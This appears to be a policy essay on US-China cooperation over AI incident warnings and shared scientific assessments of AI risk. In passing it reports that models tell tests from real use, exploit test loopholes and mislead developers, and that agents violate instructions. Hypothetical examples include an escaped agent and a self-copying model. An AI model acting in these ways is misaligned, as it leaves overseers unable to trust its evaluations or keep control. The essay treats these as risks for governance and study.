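A better line would fix only the fifth of the seven steps. If each step worked 80 percent of the time, independently of the others, a warning would get all the way through about 21 percent of the time, and a perfect line would raise that to 26 percent. These figures are only illustrative, and real steps are not independent, since a crisis might make everyone more alert or make several things fail at once. They still fit the argument in Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* that leaders' support is not enough. Without agencies that can evaluate models, set thresholds and authorise a response, that support produces "a channel rather than a process".

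The country receiving a warning may not believe it. The Center for International Security and Strategy at Tsinghua University warns that, with so much mistrust between major powers, one of them could easily misread an AI-enabled cyber incident as deliberate escalation. Suppose Chinese analysts think that one in five intrusions like the one at the port is an accident. They expect Washington to send a warning after 90 percent of accidents, but also after 30 percent of deliberate attacks, as cover. A warning then raises the probability of an accident from 20 percent to only about 43 percent, so an attack still looks more likely. If they expected Washington to lie after just 5 percent of attacks, the same warning would raise the probability to about 82 percent. Technical evidence that the analysts can check would make a warning more credible, as would a record of accurate past warnings.

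### The talks from Geneva to New York

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in November 2023 to open formal talks on AI, and officials met in Geneva in May 2024. Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) describes the meeting as the first official AI dialogue between the two countries and its results as modest. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* recounts that the United States sent technical experts led by Tarun Chhabra of the White House and Seth Center of the State Department, whereas China's team included political and foreign policy officials.

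The two governments may also have wanted different things from the talks. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, China treated them as part of stabilising the whole relationship, somewhat like earlier dialogues on climate, while the Americans wanted a specialised channel for managing risk. Beijing suspended climate talks in August 2022 to protest Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan. If it suspended an AI incident channel in a similar dispute, the channel would be closed just when a misunderstanding was most dangerous.

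The Geneva talks had no second round. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, Xiao (2026) found it remarkable that the two leading AI powers had then gone more than two years without official talks, despite a growing number of incidents involving frontier systems.

Trump and Xi restarted the process in Beijing in May 2026, with little publicity. Neither government's account of the summit explicitly mentioned technology competition, according to *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition*, from the Washington think tank CSIS. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was the first to mention an AI dialogue, and the Chinese foreign ministry confirmed it on 19 May (Malay Mail, 2026). The ministry's statement in Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) gave no date for the talks and did not mention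 incidents.

In early September, Chen (2026) reported in *US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue* on plans for the first official talks of Trump's second term devoted exclusively to AI. Bessent and He Lifeng instead discussed AI as part of their trade talks in New York. China's commerce ministry called this a first dialogue, meaning the first under the trade consultation mechanism (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026).

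Bessent told reporters on 20 September that the United States had proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security. *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks* (Sedensky, 2026) also reports that Chinese state media mentioned only issues "relating to AI". At this point, then, the mechanism was publicly an American idea.

Attaching AI to the trade talks puts it before Bessent and He, who already meet often and have the authority to settle issues, whereas a new committee of specialists might wait months for instructions. But tariffs and export controls can push AI off the agenda or make the discussion hostile. When the two men spoke by video with the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, on 6 November, Xinhua's account reported serious Chinese concern about recent American trade restrictions and did not mention AI.

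### Two texts and what they leave out

Trump and Xi met at the White House on 24 September. The next day, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) wrote in *Before the first AI crisis* that the summit had ended without a formal AI agreement. Late that evening the White House published a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), and the Chinese government published its own text on 26 September. Kelly and colleagues were still right in a narrow sense, because the two governments published separate accounts and no jointly signed document.

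The relevant lines of both texts appear in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews, 2026). They are nearly identical, with three differences:

- The White House calls the new forum the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and the Chinese government calls it the "AI Dialogue". The administration also said that the two sides had agreed to use its term, as Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reports, but Beijing evidently went on using its own.
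- The White House wrote that the countries had "established" the dialogue, and Beijing that they had agreed to establish it.
- The next exchange was due "by" November in the American version and "in" November in the Chinese one.

Only the first difference could cause trouble, because a duty officer who takes "super intelligence incident" literally might not call about an incident unless it involved an AI more intelligent than any human.

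Bessent had asked for a notification mechanism, but both texts promise a "communication channel". His term suggests that a government ought to send a warning, and theirs only that it can. Both texts also drop his condition that an incident affect national security. The negotiators may have wanted to cover more incidents, or they may have failed to agree on which ones to cover.

Bessent added in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York on 10 November that the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (ChinaTechNews, 2026), and that the channel was for alerting each other to "serious incidents". He also said that the two governments were still setting it up, according to Sputnik's *美财政部长：美国和中国启动新一轮人工智能对话* (2026). The table shows what has been made public.

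| Question | Public by 5 December 2026 | Not public |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as an incident? | Bessent's word "serious" | A definition, a list or an example |
| Who runs the channel? | Bessent and He led the September talks | The office at each end, and whether anyone is on duty at night |
| Must a government send a warning? | Neither text requires it | Any private understanding |
| What does a warning contain? | Nothing | The format, the technical detail and the rules on secrecy |
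| What happens after a warning? | Nothing | A deadline for replying, a way of checking, any joint response |
| Is the channel working? | Officials were still building it on 10 November | An opening date or a test message |

Some of this secrecy could be sensible. A published threshold would show attackers how much damage they could do before the two governments started sharing information. But keeping the contact list secret protects very little, and a company that discovers something alarming at night needs to know which office to call.

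### Whether the November exchange took place

Besides the exchange of testing practices, Bessent expected the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen to advance the dialogue. Phoenix TV's *贝森特：美方将在深圳APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能”* (2026) reported that the United States would make AI a priority there and hoped to work with China on the warning channel and testing.

Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen on 19 November, and their governments gave the differing accounts of guardrails described in the previous section. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that the two sides agreed to draw up an action plan for their relationship as a whole. Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026) describes the big disputes over AI chips and export controls as unresolved. By 5 December neither government appeared to have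 announced a session of the dialogue, named anyone who attended one or published anything about an exchange on testing.

The two governments could say that the leaders' conversation was the promised exchange, since neither September text specifies who has to take part. Officials may also have met privately. Judging by the public evidence, though, the governments kept the November deadline only technically, if at all.

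The testing exchange matters to the warning channel as well as to safety rules. One side might warn the other that a model has become dangerously good at hacking. If the Americans measure this by whether the model can break into a simulated company network, and the Chinese by how many known flaws it can exploit, the receiver can't tell whether the alert describes something new or a level its own models have already reached. The two sides could fix this without sharing their test questions. Each could describe what kind of task it uses, how much time and help the model gets, and what score it considers worrying. These descriptions would help officials judge how serious an incident is (the third step) and check what the other side has told them (the sixth).

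### A convention with a duty to warn

The Chernobyl reactor exploded on 26 April 1986, and the Soviet government told no other country. Two days later, radiation alarms went off at Forsmark, a Swedish nuclear plant more than a thousand kilometres away. Moscow acknowledged an accident that evening. By September, governments had negotiated the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident, which came into force in October. The Soviet Union, the United States and China all joined.

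The convention settles most of the points that the September texts leave open. It applies when an accident releases, or is likely to release, radioactive material that has crossed or may cross a border in amounts that could affect another country's safety. The government concerned must notify the countries that may be affected "forthwith", directly or through the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). It must give the time, place and nature of the accident, and then supply what it knows about the cause, the release, the weather and the protective measures it has taken. Every member names a contact point, and those of the IAEA and of countries with nuclear plants must be reachable at all hours.

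Its record is mixed. After the Fukushima accident in March 2011, Japan kept the IAEA informed, but other governments found the information slow and incomplete, and the agency's head flew to Tokyo a week later to ask for better information. A government that is willing to warn others can also make mistakes. In June 2008, Slovenia reported a coolant leak at its Krško plant through the European alert system, but mistakenly told some of its neighbours that it was an exercise.

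The clearest failure to get an answer came in autumn 2017, when monitoring stations across Europe detected radioactive ruthenium. The pattern of detections suggested a source in the southern Urals, where Russia reprocesses nuclear fuel at Mayak. Russia denied that Mayak was the source, and no country has accepted responsibility. The levels in Europe were too low to harm anyone, so a government could argue that the duty to notify never applied. The convention also lets each government decide whether to report accidents with nuclear weapons, and an AI agreement would face strong pressure to make a similar exception for military and intelligence systems.

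The convention may work as well as it does more because radiation is detectable than because the law requires countries to report it. A government that hides a large radioactive release knows that its neighbours' instruments will probably find it within days, so it gains little by staying silent. Some AI incidents, including the one at the port, are similarly hard to hide. But a model that copies itself inside a laboratory, or shows its developers how to make a pathogen, releases nothing that instruments abroad could detect. The other country might never find out, so a duty to warn would be very hard to enforce.

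### Hotlines that nobody answers

The United States and China have had a direct line between their leaders since 1998 and a defence telephone link since 2008. These are closer in form to the planned AI channel because neither creates a duty to warn. Their record in emergencies is poor.

In May 1999, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade during NATO's war over Kosovo. Washington said it was a mistake, but Jiang Zemin did not take Bill Clinton's call for about a week. In April 2001, after a Chinese fighter and an American surveillance plane collided near Hainan, the American ambassador spent hours trying to reach anyone in authority in Beijing. In 2021, Kurt Campbell, Biden's senior official for Asia, complained that the hotline to Beijing had rung for hours in an empty room. In February 2023, just after an American jet shot down a Chinese balloon, the American defence secretary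 asked to speak to his Chinese counterpart, and Beijing refused.

A missing operator is only part of the explanation. Chinese officials are often reluctant to speak before their leaders have settled on a position, and refusing a call is also a way to protest. Some analysts add that Beijing may believe a reliable crisis line would make the United States more willing to send ships and aircraft close to China. That last reason is less persuasive for AI, because American companies do not test models to put pressure on China, and a line to Beijing would hardly make them more careless. The other two reasons apply just as much to AI, and an escaped agent could do a lot of harm while officials in Beijing waited for instructions.

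In October 2020, American intelligence suggested that Chinese leaders feared an American attack. General Mark Milley called his Chinese counterpart, Li Zuocheng, whom he had known for years, to say that none was coming. Washington and Moscow made contact routine. From 1988, their Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, staffed around the clock, sent each other notices of missile launches and, later, thousands of messages required by arms control treaties. Daily use kept the staff familiar with the line.

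Kelly and colleagues argue that Washington and Beijing need to form this habit of talking before the first AI crisis. The two governments could begin with a weekly test message, then add short notes on minor incidents that both are willing to discuss. The sender would reveal little, and the receiver would gradually learn how far to trust the sender. In the port example, a record of true warnings could move Chinese analysts from 43 percent towards 82.

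### The cryptographic weaknesses of December 2026

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, while testing unreleased models. In the *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (December 2026), they said they had told the US government first. They named no algorithms and withheld their methods. They saw no immediate threat to the public and said the newer US post-quantum standards, which are meant to withstand future quantum computers, were unaffected. Both companies brought forward their own switch to those standards to the first half of 2027.

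The first steps of a warning worked well. Two competing companies recognised what they had found and reported it. The reporting date is not public, but the US government probably knew by 2 December, when the National Security Agency urged the most sensitive American networks to "immediately accelerate" the same switch. The United States also briefed Britain. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (The Record, December 2026) reports that the British cybersecurity agency confirmed that the discovery was new and valid and concerned algorithms now in use.

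As of 5 December, there was no public report that anyone had told China before the announcement, through the new channel or otherwise. This is only weak evidence that nobody did, because a warning might well have been kept private and the news was less than a day old.

It is unclear whether the channel was meant for this. No model escaped and nothing broke, so American officials had nothing to report if "incident" means an accident. But if it means any serious new danger from a frontier model, this is about as good an example as they are likely to get. Two governments that have never discussed which definition they are using could each act in good faith and still accuse the other of hiding things.

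Washington also had reasons to keep quiet. If it named a weak algorithm, Chinese intelligence agencies could use the information to read other countries' messages, and American agencies might hope to use the same weakness to read China's. Even a vague warning carries a risk, because it tells Chinese laboratories that there is something to find and that a good enough model can find it. But the companies disclosed that much themselves on 5 December. Since two of them made such discoveries separately, a third developer may soon do the same, and Chinese developers are only months behind the American leaders. An American official who expects a Chinese laboratory to make such a discovery next year should want Beijing to be in the habit of reporting them by then, and a reciprocal exchange of this kind can survive considerable rivalry.

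A private warning could have left out the algorithms and advised Beijing to replace its older encryption sooner. The NSA and the companies then gave everyone similar advice, and the American post-quantum standards are public, so Chinese banks can adopt them or speed up work on Chinese equivalents. Beijing lost at most some days of preparation, but it also had no known way to ask questions. According to Bloomingbit's *FT Says OpenAI, Anthropic AI Research Did Not Break RSA-2048* (December 2026), the Financial Times reported that the findings do not break RSA-2048, a standard used in online finance, but Bitcoin's price still fell sharply. A Chinese central banker who wanted to know that day whether the payment system was safe would have found a working channel very useful.

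### A club of two

The channel is a club good because the two governments that use it can keep everyone else out. But if a warning prevents a conflict between two nuclear powers by persuading Beijing that the intrusion at its port was an accident, every country benefits and none can be excluded. The same is true if the warning helps Chinese engineers stop the agent before it spreads abroad.

The information in the warning is different, because other countries get it only if Washington or Beijing passes it on. If the agent had already reached a port in Kenya, the Kenyan authorities would need the same technical details as the Chinese, but neither September text entitles them to be told. The 1986 convention comes closer to supplying a public good, since a government has to notify every country that may be affected and the IAEA relays what it learns. In the December case, Britain got a briefing,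 but most governments seem to have found out when the public did.

China has not presented the channel as a global arrangement. On 28 September, a foreign reporter asked whether the new mechanism followed the narrower American approach and could serve as a framework for global governance, according to Sputnik's *中国外交部谈中美人工智能对话机制* (2026). Foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun replied that the UN should remain the main channel, and that China was also willing to keep talking to the United States. A month later, Foreign Minister Wang Yi called on the two countries to discuss "globally applicable rules and standards", according to Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026). Neither government has published a promise to share warnings with anyone else.

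The channel for warning each other of AI incidents is a poor test of whether the two powers are in the Kindleberger trap, because each would want it even if it cared nothing for the rest of the world. Each wants it mainly to avoid a war with the other and to learn what the other's laboratories have released. Passing warnings on to other countries would be better evidence of leadership, because most of the benefit would go to countries that had contributed nothing.

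George Chen of the consultancy The Asia Group told Sedensky that the notification mechanism sets a precedent that other countries may follow. If every pair of the UN's 193 members opened its own line, they would need 18,528 lines, compared with 193 for a central relay like the IAEA's. As a much smaller first step, Washington and Beijing could agree on which kinds of warning either may pass to a third country without first asking the other.

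## A shared scientific account of AI risk

Unlike a warning about an AI incident, which reaches one government, a scientific assessment can be read by anyone. A few willing governments can supply one even if Washington and Beijing do nothing. Two international assessments now exist, and neither the United States nor China is known to have paid for them. Their weakness is limited evidence, because a handful of American companies know far more about the newest models than the scientists who write the reports.

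### What an assessment does

A scientific assessment evaluates the research on a question and reports to governments what experts agree on and what they still doubt. It usually involves no new experiments. Suppose one ministry thinks AI could already help an amateur make a pathogen, and another thinks this is hype. They could argue about safety rules for years without noticing that they disagree about a fact. An assessment can show them which tests people have run, what the results were and what evidence would settle the matter. Under the UK government's principles for the International AI Safety Report, the report should acknowledge where and why experts disagree.

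Blomquist and colleagues count such knowledge among the public goods of AI safety, but a company can keep the evidence behind it to itself.

Experts and money for an assessment are fairly easy to find, since many scientists will work for little or nothing and the secretariat is small. Access to models and incident records is harder to get because these belong to the developers. Governments also have to accept the result. A government that helped choose the experts or approve the text will find it awkward to dismiss the findings later, but it can also use that role to soften findings it dislikes.

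### The International AI Safety Report

The governments at the 2023 AI Safety Summit, including those of the United States and China, asked for a common evidence base on advanced AI when they met at Bletchley Park in England. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who shared the 2018 Turing Award, has chaired the resulting International AI Safety Report. His team published an interim version in May 2024, the first full edition in January 2025 and the second in February 2026. According to PR Newswire's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, the British government commissioned the report, and its AI Security Institute houses the secretariat.

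According to Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), more than 30 people drafted the second edition, and outside specialists, companies and civil society groups commented on it. More than 30 countries and international organisations nominated experts to an advisory panel, which gave only technical feedback. The writers had full discretion over the text, and Bengio took final responsibility for it.

A government "backs" the report by nominating an expert, which does not commit it to any finding. China nominated an expert for the 2026 edition. The United States backed the first edition but declined to back the second, as Bengio confirmed when the second came out.

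Among companies, the pattern was reversed. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI all reviewed the 2026 text, but no Chinese developer is listed among the industry reviewers. Scientists from both countries took part. Two Tsinghua University professors were senior advisers, and many of the writers work at American universities. The report therefore lost little expertise through Washington's refusal. The refusal matters more for what happens afterwards, because American officials can now treat the report as somebody else's work.

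The 2026 edition covers only risks that arise at the frontier of AI, and groups them into malicious use, malfunctions, and wider effects on society such as lost jobs. Its main findings include:

- Several companies released models in 2025 with extra safeguards, because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons.
- Criminals and groups associated with states were using AI in real cyberattacks, according to security analyses by AI companies.
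- Testing before release had become less reliable. More models could tell a test from real use, or exploit loopholes in the test, so a dangerous ability might go unnoticed.
- Twelve companies had published or updated frameworks for managing frontier risks in 2025, but most such measures remained voluntary.

The first two findings rest largely on what companies chose to disclose. They may still be accurate, since a company has little to gain from exaggerating its product's dangers unless it wants to advertise the product's power or encourage rules that burden smaller rivals. But outsiders cannot easily check whether a company that reported no problem had looked for one.

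Another difficulty is that rapid progress quickly makes an annual report out of date. Bengio and colleagues wrote that AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier. 姚 and colleagues explain that "reliably" meant succeeding 80 percent of the time. Five months later, the UN's scientific panel cited a study in which the length of certain software tasks that leading systems could complete doubled every four to seven months. At that rate, the correct figure a year after publication would be three to eight times the published one. The two shorter updates that Bengio's team published in autumn 2025 help, but a government that relies on the annual edition will often be preparing for models that developers have already replaced.

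### The UN panel and the Global Dialogue

The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (2024) proposed two assessments of AI. The United Nations would produce a broad one, whose authority would come from every country's participation, and independent scientists would write a faster, more technical one on advanced AI. It feared that a purely technical UN report might water down the discussion of risk without gaining the legitimacy that comes from including every country. Governments have ended up with a similar arrangement.

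The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI on 26 August 2025. Under the Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), the panel has 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. No more than two may share a nationality or an employer, and all must disclose conflicts of interest. The panel publishes a yearly report that may inform policy but not prescribe it. Its remit excludes military AI, so it cannot assess some of the uses that worry Washington and Beijing most.

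An open call drew more than 2,600 applications from over 140 countries. Secretary-General António Guterres recommended 40 of the applicants, and the General Assembly appointed them in February 2026. In March the members elected Bengio and the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa, a Nobel Peace Prize laureate, as co-chairs. The UN provides the secretariat but has no right to review or approve the findings, according to its *FAQ*.

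The panel presents its report each year at the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a forum that the same resolution created for all 193 member states, companies, researchers and civil society. The dialogue makes no rules. Tanner and colleagues report that the European Union stressed the need for a credible and independent scientific baseline at the first session, in Geneva in July 2026. Bengio and Ressa declined to recommend policies because they thought doing so would politicise the panel's evidence. The second session is due in New York in May 2027, and the General Assembly has not yet authorised a third.

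### How the United States and China voted

The United States did not oppose the panel at first. The General Assembly adopted the founding resolution without a vote. This was hardly an oversight by American diplomats, who at the same meeting demanded a vote on an unrelated text about the Commonwealth of Independent States, a group of former Soviet republics, and cast the only vote against it. The United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation* records both decisions. China joined the consensus on the panel, and Iraq spoke in favour of the resolution on behalf of the Group of 77 and China, a bloc of developing countries.

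Six months later the United States demanded a vote on the list of members. The list was approved by 117 votes to 2. Only the United States and Paraguay voted against it, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. China voted in favour, as did American allies in Europe and Asia, Newsday reported.

The American delegate, Lauren Lovelace, called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate and said that AI governance was "not a matter for the U.N. to dictate". But the panel has no power to dictate anything. She also said that the United States would not cede authority to bodies that authoritarian governments might influence. Of the panel's 40 members, two are Chinese, two are American and one is Russian. The Chinese and Russian members could push for softer wording, but they could hardly take control of the report.

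Her complaint that the selection was not transparent is stronger. UN bodies reviewed the applications, Guterres chose the names, and the General Assembly voted on all 40 together. Some supporters also had concerns about the process. Britain, for example, asked the panel to publish its procedures for using evidence and handling disagreements. Ukraine said it abstained because the Russian member had close links with Russian institutions, including a state-owned bank. These statements appear in the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. Better procedures would answer the complaint about transparency, and a government taking part in the process would have been well placed to ask for them.

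At the same meeting, China asked the panel to make capacity-building a "core issue". The request matches what Beijing offers through its own AI organisation and what most governments want. It could also take the panel's limited time away from frontier risk.

### What the panel produced

The United Nations' scientific panel on AI had about three months to write its first report. Its members met in person for three days and online more than sixty times. The *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) covers much more than frontier risk, including farming, schools, jobs, minority languages and child safety. The panel also addresses loss of control directly, finding that reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous systems are lacking and that evidence of AI agents violating their instructions is accumulating.

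The two assessments agree on most of this, but their agreement is weaker confirmation because they overlap in people and sources. Bengio chairs the safety report and co-chairs the UN panel, and two other panel members, Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf, were senior advisers on the safety report. The panel also cites the safety report for some of its central claims about testing. A government that doubts the safety report will therefore find little independent checking of it in the panel's work.

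The founding resolution gave the panel no new money. It required the UN to provide staff from existing resources and invited voluntary contributions. The panel thanks four donors: Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private philanthropic organisation. The United States and China, which develop almost all leading models, are not among them. This is free riding, especially by China, which praises the panel and could easily afford to contribute. The sums are small, though, and the panel met its deadline without help from either country.

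### Government institutes and their joint tests

Government testers could supply some of the evidence that the two assessments lack. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science has ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. The network began in 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its members dropped "safety" from the name at a meeting in San Diego, where Britain became coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*.

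The members have run three joint tests, mainly to find out whether institutes in different countries can test the same model and get comparable results. NIST, the American standards agency, reports that in the November 2024 pilot, members documented how each of them tested the same model and used two different software platforms. Singapore, Japan and Britain led the next test, on how well models follow safety rules in different languages (Australian Government, *Improving international testing of foundation AI models*, 2025).

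The network's most ambitious test, published in July 2025, examined AI agents. The UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* reports that one part covered fraud and leaks of sensitive information. Singapore led this work, which used about 1,500 tasks, 1,200 simulated tools and nine languages. Two models acted as agents, two others judged whether the agents had behaved safely, and people then checked those judgments.

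In English, the agents behaved safely in about 40 percent of cases. The two models' best results in any language were about 57 and 35 percent. In an earlier joint test of ordinary conversation, the highest pass rates were around 99 percent. The tests used different models and topics, so the results aren't strictly comparable, but the large gap suggests that a model that is safe to chat with may be much less safe once it can act.

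The automated judges did little better. One disagreed with the human reviewers in about 23 percent of cases and the other in about 28 percent, and in most languages they were too lenient. If human reviewers found that an agent behaved safely 40 percent of the time, and a judge disagreed with them in a quarter of all cases, always by rating unsafe behaviour as safe, the judge's figure would be 65 percent. Two governments could therefore test the same model and reach opposite conclusions about whether to allow it, only because one used an automated judge.

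In the other part, institutes from Britain, Australia and the EU tested two open models on hacking tasks. They varied one setting at a time, such as the number of attempts or the amount of text a model could produce. Doubling the text limit from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens (short pieces of text) added almost no successes. The models ran into faults in the test environment on 13 to 40 percent of the tasks they failed, so the test may have understated their abilities. A stronger model would probably have worked around the faults.

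These results are useful for method, but they provide very little information about the most dangerous systems, because the hacking tests used only open models and the network did not name any model in the exercise. The United States is not among the named participants in either of the two later tests, but it has not left the network. The network's first guidance for outside evaluators, completed around its 2026 meeting in Seoul, builds on a document from NIST (the UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026)).

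China has never been a member of the network, which tested agents in Mandarin without a Chinese institute taking part. China has its own counterpart, the China AI Safety and Development Association, and the Chinese academy that proposed pooling test methods in July 2026 could become the centre of a second group. The exchange of testing practices that Washington and Beijing planned for November could keep the two groups' methods comparable.

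Chinese experts seem open to such work. 姚 and colleagues call the first International AI Safety Report a landmark, and see the science of safety as common ground for countries even as safety becomes less of a political priority. They want shared tests, risk frameworks and incident reporting to become global public goods, partly because governments find technical cooperation less sensitive than negotiating rules.

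### What the climate panel survived

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which two UN agencies founded in 1988, is the usual model for a scientific assessment. Its authors are unpaid, and governments cover most of its small central budget through voluntary contributions. Scientists write the full reports. Governments must then agree on every sentence of each summary for policymakers, while the authors make sure the wording still matches the science.

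Governments approve the summaries of reports by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which gives them a stake in the result but also lets them remove material they dislike. In Berlin in 2014, they removed figures that grouped emissions by countries' income level, because some feared the grouping would weaken their position in climate negotiations. Approval also doesn't guarantee acceptance. Governments approved the IPCC's report on 1.5°C of warming in October 2018, but two months later the United States, Saudi Arabia, Russia and Kuwait refused to let a UN climate conference "welcome" it.

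| | International AI Safety Report | UN panel on AI | Climate panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main support | Britain | Germany, Japan, Spain, a private fund and UN staff | Voluntary payments by many governments |
| Final say over the text | The chair and writers | The 40 members | Authors for full reports; governments and authors for summaries |
| Full report | About once a year | Once a year | Every five to eight years |
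| United States | Declined to back the 2026 edition | Voted against the list of members | Ordered its own withdrawal in January 2026 |
| China | Nominated an expert | Voted for the list; has two members | Member |

Neither AI assessment gives governments a veto, which is probably the right choice for now. Line-by-line approval would take too long in a field where the facts change within months, and the United States and China could each block sentences about their own companies. The drawback is that no government has formally endorsed the findings, so officials who dislike them can ignore them, as Washington has largely done.

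The IPCC has also shown that an assessment can continue without American support. The United States had usually been its largest donor, at about $2 million a year. When the first Trump administration stopped paying in 2017, European governments gave more. In February 2025, American officials stayed away from a planning meeting in Hangzhou, and American universities organised to nominate authors in the government's place. Trump ordered a full withdrawal in January 2026, and the IPCC carried on with its seventh assessment.

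It could do so because the United States could not withdraw most of the evidence. Scientists in dozens of countries measure temperature, sea level and carbon dioxide, and they can check one another's results. Some of the data depend heavily on the United States, which has supplied about half of the floats that measure the temperature of the deep ocean. Losing those floats would damage climate science more than losing an American delegate or $2 million. Most of the evidence about frontier AI is similarly dependent on the United States.

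### The evidence that companies hold

The UN panel acknowledges its dependence on companies. Developers largely design the safety tests for their own models. Some laws require some disclosure, but government experts mainly see the test data that developers choose to share. The panel concludes that assurance of safety depends largely on developers' goodwill. It cites Anthropic's own publications about Claude Mythos Preview even for its observation that nobody outside the companies verifies their risk thresholds.

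The founding resolution does not entitle the panel to see an unreleased model, the results of a dangerous-capability test or a report of an internal accident, and Bengio's team has no such right either. American government testers see more through their agreements with five developers, but those agreements do not oblige anyone to share the results with an international assessment. For example, an assessment published the week before Anthropic and OpenAI announced the cryptographic weaknesses on 5 December 2026 would have missed one of the year's most important discoveries, and its writers would have had no way of knowing about it.

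Developers release long documents about their new models, independent researchers test the public versions, and open models with similar abilities follow some months later. This published evidence is probably enough for a government deciding how to use AI in its schools. It is much less useful for preventing a catastrophe, because by the time outsiders can examine an ability in an open model, anyone can download that model.

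Even full access would not remove all the doubt, because models that detect a test can mislead their own developers. One promising method checks a model's internal activity for signs of dishonesty, but the panel points out that outside evaluators can apply it to closed models only if developers give them deeper access. Even with that access, no assessment could yet estimate the danger point as precisely as the players in the threshold experiments needed.

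Even so, the assessments lack a great deal of information that others already have. Assessment teams need to know how a model scored on tests of dangerous abilities, how the developer ran those tests, and how often the safeguards failed, but they do not need model weights or instructions for making a pathogen. Canada's AI safety institute argues for sharing evaluation methods as openly as possible while withholding sensitive details, such as data on weapons and ways around safeguards. Participants in the discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarise suggested separating what companies should tell the public from what they should tell only evaluators and official institutions. An assessment team could use the restricted information to check a conclusion without publishing the details.

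The scientific assessment of AI is therefore readily available as a document but provides far too little new information about the frontier. Ordinary free riding explains the missing donations but not the missing information, since American companies and testers already have the results and sharing a summary would cost them almost nothing. They hold back because of commercial secrecy, security, and Washington's dislike of the bodies that would receive the information.

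China could fill part of the gap by having its developers publish their own test results, but it cannot report what happens inside American laboratories. The United States could report this without rejoining anything. If the developers agreed, its Center for AI Standards and Innovation could publish a short summary after each round of tests, leaving out the dangerous details, and both groups of scientists could cite it.

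## Whether others can fill the gap

Britain, Germany, Japan and Spain have helped pay for scientific assessments of AI that neither the United States nor China helped fund. If other countries, international institutions or companies could also supply safety rules and incident warnings without those two powers, the lack of a leading power would be a problem but hardly a trap. This objection goes further than Keohane and Snidal's argument that a few large states could do a hegemon's job together, because here the two largest states would not be among them.

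Global health and international finance are two tests of whether others can replace the United States. In health, the United States left and others tried to take its place. It stayed during the 2008 financial crisis, so the question there is whether anyone else could have done what it did.

### Health after the American withdrawal

In *Beware the Kindleberger Trap in Global Health Governance*, Jin (2020) described Covid-19 as a stress test for a system that depends on global public goods, which the leading power generally funds. But Trump halted American payments to the World Health Organization (WHO) in April 2020 and gave notice of withdrawal in July. Joe Biden cancelled the withdrawal when he took office.

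Others did step in. The WHO and two international health organisations, Gavi and CEPI, set up COVAX, a scheme to buy vaccines and share them among countries. It aimed to deliver two billion doses by the end of 2021, but delivered its billionth only in mid-January 2022. Rich countries had bought most of the early supply, and India, which COVAX expected to supply many of its doses, restricted exports. COVAX could raise money and organise deliveries, but it could not make vaccine-producing countries release doses.

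Trump ordered a second withdrawal from the WHO in January 2025, and it took effect a year later. The United States had given the organisation about $1.28 billion in 2022 and 2023. Several sources replaced part of this:

- Member states raised their compulsory dues by 20 percent, which brings in about $90 million a year.
- China promised $500 million over five years.
- Other governments and foundations pledged at least $210 million at an event in May 2025.

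Even if all of this were new money and the whole $210 million arrived within two years, it would add up to about $590 million for each two-year budget, less than half of what the United States had paid. The WHO dealt with the rest by cutting its planned budget for 2026 and 2027 from $5.3 billion to $4.2 billion. It expected to lose more than 2,000 jobs, nearly a quarter of its staff.

China's pledge was large by its own standards. According to the Center for Global Development's *Escaping the Kindleberger Trap*, China had promised only $99 million since the early 2000s to the Global Fund, which fights AIDS, tuberculosis and malaria. The centre thought China was unlikely to fill the largest gaps, but it also noted that Britain was cutting foreign aid to 0.3 percent of national income and France was cutting its own by 40 percent. A leader's retreat can weaken the countries that might replace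 it, since European governments were shifting money to defence because they could rely less on the United States.

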